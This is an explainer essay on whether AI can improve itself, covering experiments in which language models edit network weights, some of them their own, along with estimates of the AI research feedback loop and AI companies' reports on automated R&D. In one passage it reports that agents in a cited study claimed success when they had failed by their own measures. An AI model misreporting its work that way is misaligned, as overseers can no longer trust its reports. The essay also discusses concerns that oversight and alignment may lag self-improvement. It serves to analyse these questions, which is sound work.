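In November 2026, three groups reported that language models had improved neural networks by editing the networks' weights, usually with a short piece of code, instead of training them. In two of the studies, the model edited its own weights, which is close to what RicG feared.

### Astra stops a small model from repeating itself

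Rikiya Takehi and three collaborators published a blog post called *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November. In its best-known experiment, GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model from Alibaba with about 800 million weights. Astra changed 131,072 of its weights, or 0.016%, and Qwen's score on the maths test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

*«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how Astra found the fault. Astra had access to Qwen's weights through Python and read Qwen's answers to practice problems. Qwen kept repeating the same pieces of reasoning, and 93% of its MATH-500 answers reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra traced the repetition to layers 15 and 19, where it found a direction linked to the loops. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in the residual stream, which a layer can add strongly, weakly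 or not at all. After Astra removed this direction from the two layers' feed-forward weights, only 33.1% of the answers reached the limit.

Qwen's score could have risen only because it finished more of its answers, without it getting any better at maths. The share of answers it finished went up by about 60 percentage points, which is enough to account for the whole 40-point rise in its score. Other tests fit this explanation. Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, and its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 21% to 62.3%. Following instructions has little to do with algebra, but a model that gets stuck in a loop will fail at both, so fixing the loops would raise both scores.

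Takehi and his collaborators also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that hardly ever loops, but its maths did not meaningfully improve. Its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove. This matters for self-improvement because the mistakes that frontier models still make are probably more like Gemma's than Qwen's.

The size of Qwen's gain also depends on the sampling settings, which control how each next token is picked. Settings that allow more randomness, or that penalise recently used tokens, can also break a loop. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the blogger Curtis Pyke that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings. If the gain shrinks because the unedited Qwen loops less under those settings, a user could get part of the benefit without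 changing any weights.

### Networks that are really programs

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London spent three days on two other claims from the post: that Astra can write a small network's weights from scratch, and that it can tell from the weights what a network does. Both bear on whether Astra understands weights well enough to edit them deliberately. The group did not rerun the Qwen edit.

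Takehi and colleagues asked Astra for a network of 20,486 weights that plays Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Astra had to give all the weights in one reply, without running any code. Its network scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million training steps. The training was probably badly tuned, since another group reported about 679 for a trained network, though possibly under different conditions. In the replication, three new networks from Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that the researchers had made up, so it can't simply have remembered a network.

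Astra seems to decide on a strategy first and then choose weights that carry it out. Its Breakout network uses only 815 of its weights. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Claude Opus 5, released in July, could already write a strong strategy in Python, which scored 580, but the network it wrote scored only about 31. The new ability is therefore mainly translating programs into weights.

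The researchers then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to turn the Breakout network back into Python without running the network. Both finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions checked. RicG's argument requires this conversion from network to code, but this network was originally a program. A network trained in the normal way uses nearly all of its weights, most of them small, and doesn't reduce to a few on/off switches.

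The method also works much less well when nobody can state the rules. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again in one reply and without seeing any images. Astra's networks classified 49.6% of images correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0%, and a trained network of the same design gets 96.7%. Herd drew a similar distinction in his argument with RicG, between arithmetic and abilities that depend on experience.

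Astra and Claude named the right game from the weights of every game-playing network they saw. This is easier than it sounds, because the first layer of such a network is nearly a picture of the board, and a person can see the paddle in a simple heatmap. When the researchers trained networks on new games, Astra usually recovered the layout but missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found all nine holes but not which action hits a mole.

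Willison (2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, running on his laptop, could also interpret weights. In the replication, the same model named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts (38%), compared with 15% when the researchers had shuffled the weights. The model was getting some information from the weights, but one successful run makes it look much better at this than it is.

A language model can also find structure in a network's weights without correctly identifying what it represents. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text. In one network, Claude correctly grouped outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and identified them as the vehicles in a well-known set of images. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to other outputs. Claude still found the group, but it named the outputs according to the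 standard order and was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted. It also mistook a network trained on satellite images for one trained on photos of animals.

Ahmed didn't test editing, but he warns that a model may find a helpful edit by search rather than by understanding the network. Such an edit raises the score just as much as one based on understanding, but it doesn't add to the knowledge that would make the next edit easier.

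Trial and error also risks damage that the test doesn't measure. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark that limits how much a model can search, finds that models can write small working networks but still can't patch a large language model precisely enough to avoid severe side effects. The Qwen edit seems lucky, since its one small change helped on all three tests.

### A model edits a copy of itself

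In the second study, Fan and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B, a downloadable model with 27 billion weights, edit its own weights. Each session starts with the model's graded answers to 256 practice maths problems. The model can write Python code to read and change the weights of a copy of itself, and it can run the copy up to 20 times, either to answer practice problems or to record activations. The researchers blocked training software, so every new value has to come from the model's own code.

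To check whether an edit helps, the model can request a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. The sampling software isn't perfectly repeatable, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of the edit's effect, but the comparison is fair over many problems.

In one session, 80.5% of the starting answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of those that finished were right. The model concluded that it reasoned well but didn't know when to stop. It averaged its activations over answers that finished and over answers that didn't, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, *u*. It then weakened this direction in the matrices through which a layer adds to the residual stream:

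new W = W − α *u* *u*ᵀ W

Here W is the matrix, α is the share of the direction to remove, and *u* has length 1. Suppose an unedited layer outputs only two numbers, (5, 10), and *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The output contains 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11 units of *u*. Removing 5% takes away 0.55 units and leaves (4.67, 9.56), while removing all of it leaves (−1.6, 1.2).

The model first tried editing late layers, where the two kinds of answer differed most, but those edits mostly made it worse. A 5% edit at layer 8 did better in all three of its tests, so the model submitted it. Fan and colleagues then compared the original and edited versions on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. An edit with no effect would do this well about 4% of the time.

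For the next eight sessions, Fan and colleagues added a check. Once the model had settled on an edit, their software tested it once on 256 practice problems that the model couldn't otherwise use. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Session | Edit | Check | Decision | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised the time-step bias by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5 |
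| 2 | Reversed and strengthened one direction in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 3 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 4 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 5 | Changed the decay rate in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 6 | Changed the decay rate in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 7 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |

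The time-step bias is a setting in the layers that make up three quarters of this model. Like the state-space models that H3 improved on, these layers keep a running summary of the text, and the bias affects how quickly they forget. In session 8 the model reasoned that faster forgetting would stop long chains of thought from getting stuck. The best edit adds the same number to the bias in every such layer. Finding it took a sensible guess and a good test but no knowledge of any circuit, and a researcher trying different values might have found it too.

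As with the smaller Qwen, the gain comes from finishing more answers. The original model finished 66.4% of its answers to the new problems before running out of tokens, and 57.2% of all its answers were right, which is 86.1% of the finished ones. After session 8's edit, it finished 73.9% and got 63.8% right, which is 86.3% of the finished ones. The figure for session 2 is again 86.1%. The extra finished answers may belong to harder problems, in which case a steady percentage could hide a small improvement in reasoning. But the edits could have produced nearly all of their gains just by getting the model to stop before it ran out of tokens.

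Finishing more often is still a real improvement for anyone using the model. The edited model also needs less compute to run than one that reaches the same accuracy by thinking longer, because the change stays in the weights. But once the model always finishes, repairing this kind of fault can't improve it any further.

### Does choosing the best session inflate the result?

The paper's summary reports a gain of 6.6 points, which comes from session 8, the best of eight. Picking the highest of several noisy results usually overstates the effect, but chance can't explain most of this gain. The 95% interval for session 8 is 5.0 to 8.1 points, and if all eight sessions had the same true effect, picking the highest would add only about one point on average. Fan and colleagues also fixed the test in advance, used problems that no session had seen, and reported all eight sessions.

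The figure is a misleading guide to what one session achieves. If each withdrawn edit counts as no change, the average gain over the eight sessions is 1.4 points. Fan and colleagues had also completed four earlier sessions of the 27B model, under other versions of the protocol. Only one of those led to a submitted edit, the one that gained 1.1 points. The average gain over all twelve sessions is about 1 point.

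A user couldn't have identified session 8 by its check score, either. Session 2 scored highest on the check, with 6.6 points, while sessions 1 and 8 scored only 2.5 each. Someone who ran eight sessions and kept the edit with the highest check score would have gained 4.0 points on the new problems.

Fan and colleagues also report that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, with each submitted edit replacing the one before. But the order of the sessions is arbitrary, because every session started from the original weights and they differed only in their random seeds. The rise is therefore not evidence that the model is getting better at improving itself. Three different results can come in six orders, and only one of these rises throughout. If session 8 had come first, accuracy would have risen to 63.8% and then fallen to 57.8% when session 1's edit replaced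 session 8's.

The model's withdrawals of its own edits are more impressive than the rising line. In an earlier session, it found an edit that helped on ten looping problems it had picked itself, but withdrew the edit when the improvement almost disappeared on a broader set of thirty problems. This judgment is useful because the agents in Bai and colleagues' study sometimes reported success when they had failed by their own measurements. The task made the judgment easier, because the instructions were to make an edit only if the evidence supported one, and a maths score is much easier to interpret than an explanation of a circuit.

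### Repairing a damaged copy

If an edit fails to improve an undamaged model, nobody can tell whether the edit was bad or there was nothing to fix. Fan and colleagues therefore damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random noise, after which the copy solved none of its problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt.

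The model compared the largest weight in each matrix it examined with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model then limited every weight in the damaged matrix to 15 times the median. It did the same in 19 other matrices because it wrongly believed that the damage was widespread. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 new problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0%, so the unnecessary changes had lowered its score by 22 percentage points.

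The repair also worked on tasks that the model hadn't used in the session. On six sets of problems with images, the repaired copy scored 70.2%, up from 7.3% before the edit, compared with 84.3% for the original. This is good evidence that the edit removed the cause of the fault and not just its effect on maths problems.

However, the fault was unusually easy to find. The noise was 200 times as large as the normal spread of the weights, and the researchers chose this strength because weaker noise hardly affected the model. With noise 60 times the normal spread, the copy still solved 66.7% of a set of easy problems, compared with 69.8% for the original. A short script that lists the largest outliers would also have found the damaged matrix. A trained model's limits probably don't show up as a few enormous weights in one place, so the repair is more relevant to recovering from hardware faults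 than to becoming more capable.

### Why the smaller versions failed

Fan and colleagues gave the same two tasks to versions of Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. None of them improved itself or repaired its copy:

- The 2B model made no edit. About 90% of its code failed, and at one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".
- The 4B model added random noise to its weights. In each of 17 paired tests, the unedited version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited one solved none. The model kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end.
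- The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests couldn't reveal any loss. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

The smaller models could all change their weights, or could have with working code, but they couldn't run a fair experiment and act on the result. On the repair task, the 9B model's code printed the spread of values in every matrix. The spread in the damaged matrix was about eight times as large as in any other, but the model didn't comment on it.

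Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability "emerges with scale". The evidence is thin, because each smaller model had only one complete session per task. Under the same token limit as the smaller models, the 27B model didn't produce a useful edit of itself either, although it recognised this and withdrew. It succeeded after the researchers lowered the limit on its practice answers, which made each test faster and let it run more. The researchers also ran eight sessions with the extra check, but none of these used the smaller models. The repair task is a fairer comparison because all four sizes had the same limits, and in that task only the 27B model found the damage.

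If the pattern holds, stronger models should waste fewer sessions and catch more bad edits. But a frontier model that rarely loops could be an excellent editor and still find few faults that a small edit can fix.

### When the edited model writes the next edit

Fan and colleagues leave it to future work to have the edited model run the next session. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, did this with Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size. Each generation goes through this cycle:

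1. The current model answers 500 maths problems four times each and can read all its answers.
2. Eight separate sessions of the model study its weights and activations, and each writes a program that makes one edit. Limits on the edits keep them small.
3. The researchers' software tests every edit on 500 other problems, called the gate, which the model never sees.
4. The edit with the largest gain becomes part of the weights. If no edit helps, the model stays as it was.
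5. The resulting model starts the next generation, with access to the programs and scores from earlier ones.

Over five generations, the model's accuracy on the gate rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. The first four generations gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, or 24, 10, 2 and 14 more correct answers out of the 2,000 in each test. The fifth produced no change worth keeping, so accuracy stayed the same.

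Choosing the best edit inflates these numbers more directly than it did in Fan and colleagues' study, because the same test both selects the edit and measures its gain. Suppose eight edits have no real effect, but their measured gains vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the best of the eight would appear to gain about 0.7 points. The actual noise may differ, but a gain of two answers in 2,000 is too small to distinguish from luck.

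Zhang and Li therefore held out another 500 problems that were not used to choose edits. On these, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers in 2,000. This 1.45-point gain is a better estimate of the improvement than the 2.50-point gain on the gate, though they give no margin of error for it. They also don't report how much of it came from answers that would otherwise have run out of tokens.

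The gains add up here because each accepted edit stays in the weights. They would compound only if earlier edits also made the model better at writing later ones.

Zhang and Li write that the editor improves together with the model it edits. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they never had the original model write the later edits. If the original could have written them just as well, the five generations were only a longer search, with 40 attempts instead of eight. A later editor could also do better because it has the records from earlier generations, without being more skilled than the first. And it isn't obvious why a 1.45-point gain on maths problems would make a model noticeably better at choosing directions in its own weights.

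A fairly simple experiment could settle whether the gains compound. The original model and the edited one would each write a batch of edits for the same network, working from the same records. Consistently better edits from the edited model would be direct evidence of compounding. Because the gains are so small, each model would need to write far more than eight edits.

The pattern of gains doesn't suggest compounding either. If each improvement led to a larger one, later generations should have gained more than earlier ones, but the first two account for 1.7 of the 2.5 points gained on the gate. Five noisy numbers aren't enough to rule out compounding, though. The easiest faults may also have been fixed first, so later generations may have been better editors working on harder faults.

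People also contributed more to these edits than the phrase "self-editing" implies. In their instructions, Zhang and Li suggested comparing activations on right and wrong answers and removing the difference. Fan and colleagues supplied a function that removes a direction from a matrix. The models still had to choose the layers, the examples and the strength of the edit, but they were applying a known technique. Inventing a technique that works on ordinary reasoning errors, as RicG's scenario requires, would be a much larger step.

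Testing also takes a lot of computing power. Each generation needs about 20,000 long answers: 2,000 for the model to study, 2,000 to score the current model on the gate and 16,000 to score the eight edits. Researchers could instead train the model on graded answers in the ordinary way, and it would be useful to know how much that would have improved it. Goworek and colleagues think running a frontier model to build or edit a network may well cost more than training the network from scratch, which would weaken the case for editing as a route to self-improvement.

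### Training data and code instead of weight edits

A model can help improve itself without editing its weights directly. In SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), the model writes its own training data and chooses some of the training settings. Ordinary training then changes the weights. Fan and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning first trains the model to write data that helps. Zhang and Li note that SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode, so the improved model doesn't write the next round of data. They see the same gap in most earlier work and designed their experiment to fill it.

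The Darwin Gödel Machine instead uses programming agents that rewrite the software around a language model, such as its tools and instructions, while the model's weights stay fixed. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. The Darwin version instead tests whether the new agent performs better. It comes closer to a self-improving loop than SEAL does, because rewriting software is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming can also get better at rewriting itself. But all the agents run on the same fixed model, so they can only make better use of its existing abilities.

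Both systems can improve by trying changes and keeping those that score well, which doesn't require understanding what happens inside the network. The edit in session 8 was found the same way.

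## Is the research loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The third link requires better models to improve research enough to keep the loop going. Whether they do depends on the loop gain, *g*, which is the size of the next improvement that one unit of improvement produces. It is equivalent to *k* in Fermi's pile, so if *g* is below 1, a first improvement of size 1 leads to a total improvement of 1 / (1 − *g*).

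With a *g* of 0.3, the total is 1.43, so the loop adds less than half of the original improvement. With a *g* of 0.9, the total is 10. If *g* is 1 or above, the total grows without limit. Small errors in estimating *g* matter a lot near this threshold, since raising *g* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20.

Progress continues even when *g* is below 1, because AI companies hire more people and buy more chips every year, and each addition starts a new chain of improvements. The loop then multiplies the effect of these additions, but can't keep accelerating without them.

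### A first estimate of the loop gain

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Their answer depends on three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is how much 1% more research effort improves algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists set the return at 1. It would be 2 if doubling the number of researchers quadrupled efficiency, as Ho and Whitfill explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.
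2. The effect of efficiency on models. The economists measure a model's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points.
3. The effect of better models on research. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Sixteen increases of 9% multiply to about 4, so each point added 9%.

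If a company increases its research effort by 1%, its algorithms become 1% more efficient, its next model gains 0.065 points, and the better model increases research effort by another 0.59%. The loop gain, meaning the size of each increase relative to the one before it, is therefore about 0.6, and an initial improvement would grow to about 2.4 times its original size.

For the loop gain to reach 1, each additional point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

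Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In a note for METR (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Other estimates in the economists' paper give very different loop gains. By one estimate, efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the loop gain is about 1.2, which is above the threshold. By another, algorithms for small models improve only 1.5-fold a year, which gives a loop gain of about 0.2.

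The productivity figure is just as uncertain. The economists think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would give a loop gain of about 0.3.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the economists think the effect has been growing. In an extreme case, the first eight points might have added nothing, and the last eight might have produced the whole fourfold gain. Each recent point would then have added 19%, enough to put the loop above the threshold of 1 today. The best single guess is still below 1, but it is too uncertain to rely on safely when planning.

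This estimate also leaves out revenue. A company with better models can earn more and spend the money on more chips for experiments and larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop can push the system over the threshold even if the research loop falls short by itself, though they expect the revenue loop to work more slowly than the research loop.

### Why a tenfold speed-up may save almost no time

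The estimate covers AI research as a whole, of which interpretability is only one part. Suppose it makes up a share *s* of the work that limits progress, and AI makes it *f* times faster. If everything else takes as long as before:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*f*)

If a hypothetical 100-day project spends 5 days on interpretability, making that part ten times faster saves 4.5 days and makes the whole project only 1.05 times as fast. Even instant interpretability would save only 5 days. If interpretability took 50 of the 100 days, the same tenfold speedup would shorten the project to 55 days, making it 1.82 times as fast. These shares are illustrative, because nobody has published a measurement of *s*.

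Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

The formula is misleading when a discovery changes the rest of the work. If an interpretability finding let the company predict which training experiments would fail, it might halve the other 95 days. The project would then take 48 days and be 2.1 times as fast, although interpretability took only 5 days to begin with. Goodfire's probes had this kind of effect when they made grading about 90 times cheaper. RicG's scenario is the extreme case, since a model that could rewrite itself as code would make most of the training work unnecessary. The formula is therefore a good guide to the value of labelling features faster, but it can't be used to estimate the value of a major discovery.

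A loop can also start strongly and then slow down because AI doesn't speed up some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a company's chips is at 50% of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. The gain from the edits that stopped Qwen from running out of tokens is limited in a similar way.

Computing power is the most likely bottleneck. The economists cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. If progress depends on running experiments, thousands of extra AI researchers will add little unless they can learn more from each one. The existing evidence on whether labour can replace computing power is inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of each and comparing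 the results, but acknowledge that this would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers whether they would make more progress with twice the researchers or twice the computing power.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. The direct evidence therefore has to come from inside AI companies, which choose what to measure and publish.

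By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its systems, and engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, a typical respondent reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports these figures and Anthropic's warning that they probably overstate the real gain.

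In September, Anthropic introduced an index that measures how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. AL4 means Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large chunks under close direction. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area.

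IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into a hierarchy of 542 types. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. A consistent bias in these ratings could raise or lower the 26% figure, but is less likely to explain the whole rise since February.

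The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. If the 26% had taken no time, and was typical of the work that limits progress, Anthropic's research would be 1.35 times as fast, before counting Claude's help with the rest. Anthropic's own estimate is also fairly modest. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI (as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

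OpenAI reports a similar pattern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. This spending jumped in late July, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model quickly led to more use of AI in research, as the third link requires. But spending figures can't show whether the research improved.

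OpenAI also found that its researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since its records began in January 2025, though it notes that its computing power had grown a lot too. Agents succeeded at more of their tasks than in January, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law implies.

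OpenAI also has its own index, which covers tasks such as fixing research systems and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on it, and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or their weights, so *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an explainer on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, warns against reading 57.9% as how far AI has come towards recursive self-improvement.

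The companies don't find these numbers reassuring. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for long. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear alignment work might not speed up as much as capabilities work. That could happen even at a loop gain well below 1.

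### What outsiders have found

METR published the newest outside assessment, a report on Anthropic, on 5 November 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of this acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty".

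If the acceleration means the extra year of progress, AI accounts for 0.8 years of it. Without AI, Anthropic would have made 1.2 years of progress instead of 2, so AI made its progress about 1.7 times as fast. That fits the company's August statement that its research was faster, but less than twice as fast.

The two estimates aren't fully independent, though. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, as Salvaggio notes. In an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys because people find it hard to judge such gains accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before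 AI fully automated it.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). R&D World describes the test in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and received the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate computing credits. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

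The agents read earlier work, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers without help. But like the interpretability agents, they were bad at deciding which hypothesis was worth the time and at noticing when an approach had failed. Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000 budget. Their reviewing tools identified many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly failed to fix them and gave too much weight to the most lenient tool.

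This evidence comes from only two projects, and the reviewers may have been harder to please because they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. But a difference in taste doesn't easily explain complaints about experiments that made no sense.

Anthropic reported a much better result from a different kind of project, in which agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents came close to solving the problem after more than 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week. The result may be better because this task has a score, which a research paper lacks. Researchers can measure how much of the stronger model's ability the supervision brings out, so an agent can tell when an idea has worked.

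Models' judgment may be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models. That result needs an outside check, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied lacked judgment.

Agents can make little progress even when they have a clear score to improve. METR tried six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 successive steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models, with budgets of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of work, to gain 1%, so $10,000 of human work would yield about 4%. Further gains were hard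 for anyone to find because people had already optimised the starting version heavily, but a self-improving loop would soon face the same difficulty, since each round starts from the improvements made in earlier rounds.

### Does a better model write better improvements?

None of these measurements directly tests whether an improved system is better at producing the next improvement. AIDE², which rewrites the software around a language model but not the model itself, comes close. 虎嗅网 reports that it ran unattended for eight days and found seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks it hadn't seen. Nobody showed that the seventh version was better than the first at finding improvements, and nobody has tested this for the models that edited their own weights either.

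*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. But the studies don't yet establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

The loop might not sustain itself, partly because of the cost of checking changes. Wang Lingyi (2026), writing for the same Chinese site, cites research in which checking took 75% to 94% of the total cost of self-improvement. Even a model that came up with changes for free would cut the total cost by only 6% to 25%. A better model could save more by proposing fewer bad changes, which would leave fewer to test. Wang also reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of the proposed code changes involved little human interaction. So people can still be doing a lot of the work when AI writes most of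 the code.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the think tank RAND, that no laboratory systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. They add that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

None of the published measurements isolates interpretability, either. The closest is Anthropic's figure for safety work, which used about 6% of the computing power for AI research in one week of July, as Raj reports. Safety work's share of the computing power for research done by AI was about 12%. Anthropic warns that computing power isn't a fair measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without using much of it. If it were, interpretability's share at Anthropic would be close to the 5% in the first illustration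 or below it, since interpretability is only one part of safety work. The company could make a better estimate from the task records behind its automation index, by counting how often a project had to wait for an interpretability result and how often such a result changed what the team did next.

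## Is it safer to experiment on GPT-2 than on a frontier model?

Most of the published interpretability agents study GPT-2 or other small networks, mainly because researchers can get at the weights. That might seem to make the work safe as well, since GPT-2 can barely hold a conversation. But the risk of an experiment has three parts:

- **Subject:** what the network under study could do, especially if the experiment made it more capable.
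- **Investigator:** what the model running the experiment can do, and what people permit it to do.
- **Findings:** where else someone could apply the results.

GPT-2 is less dangerous to experiment on than a frontier model. But choosing it doesn't change the model that writes the experiments, and it limits where the findings can be used only if they don't work on larger networks.

### What GPT-2 can do

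GPT-2 comes in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion weights. All four learned only to continue text. If someone asks GPT-2 to write a patching experiment, it writes whatever might plausibly come next on a web page, which could be another request or something that looks like code but doesn't run. It can take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, so its program and results would soon be too long to fit.

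OpenAI mentions a 2019 tool that used GPT-2 to complete code for programmers. But finishing a line that a programmer has started is much easier than choosing a hypothesis, testing it and noticing that the test was unfair. Even the 2-billion-weight Qwen, a far newer model than GPT-2, failed at most of the code it wrote when Fan and colleagues asked it to edit itself. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, says in the notes to *nanochat*, his program for training small language models, that talking to a model of GPT-2's level is like talking to a kindergartener.

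### What OpenAI feared in 2019

OpenAI nevertheless thought it was too risky to release all of GPT-2 at once. It released the smallest version in February 2019, the next two in May and August, and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps left time to study the risks and benefits as the models got larger.

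The fear was that people would misuse GPT-2's text. Synced (2019) gives fake news as the main example, and OpenAI also discussed spam, phishing and propaganda. Some evidence supported this fear. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select GPT-2's samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for their cause.

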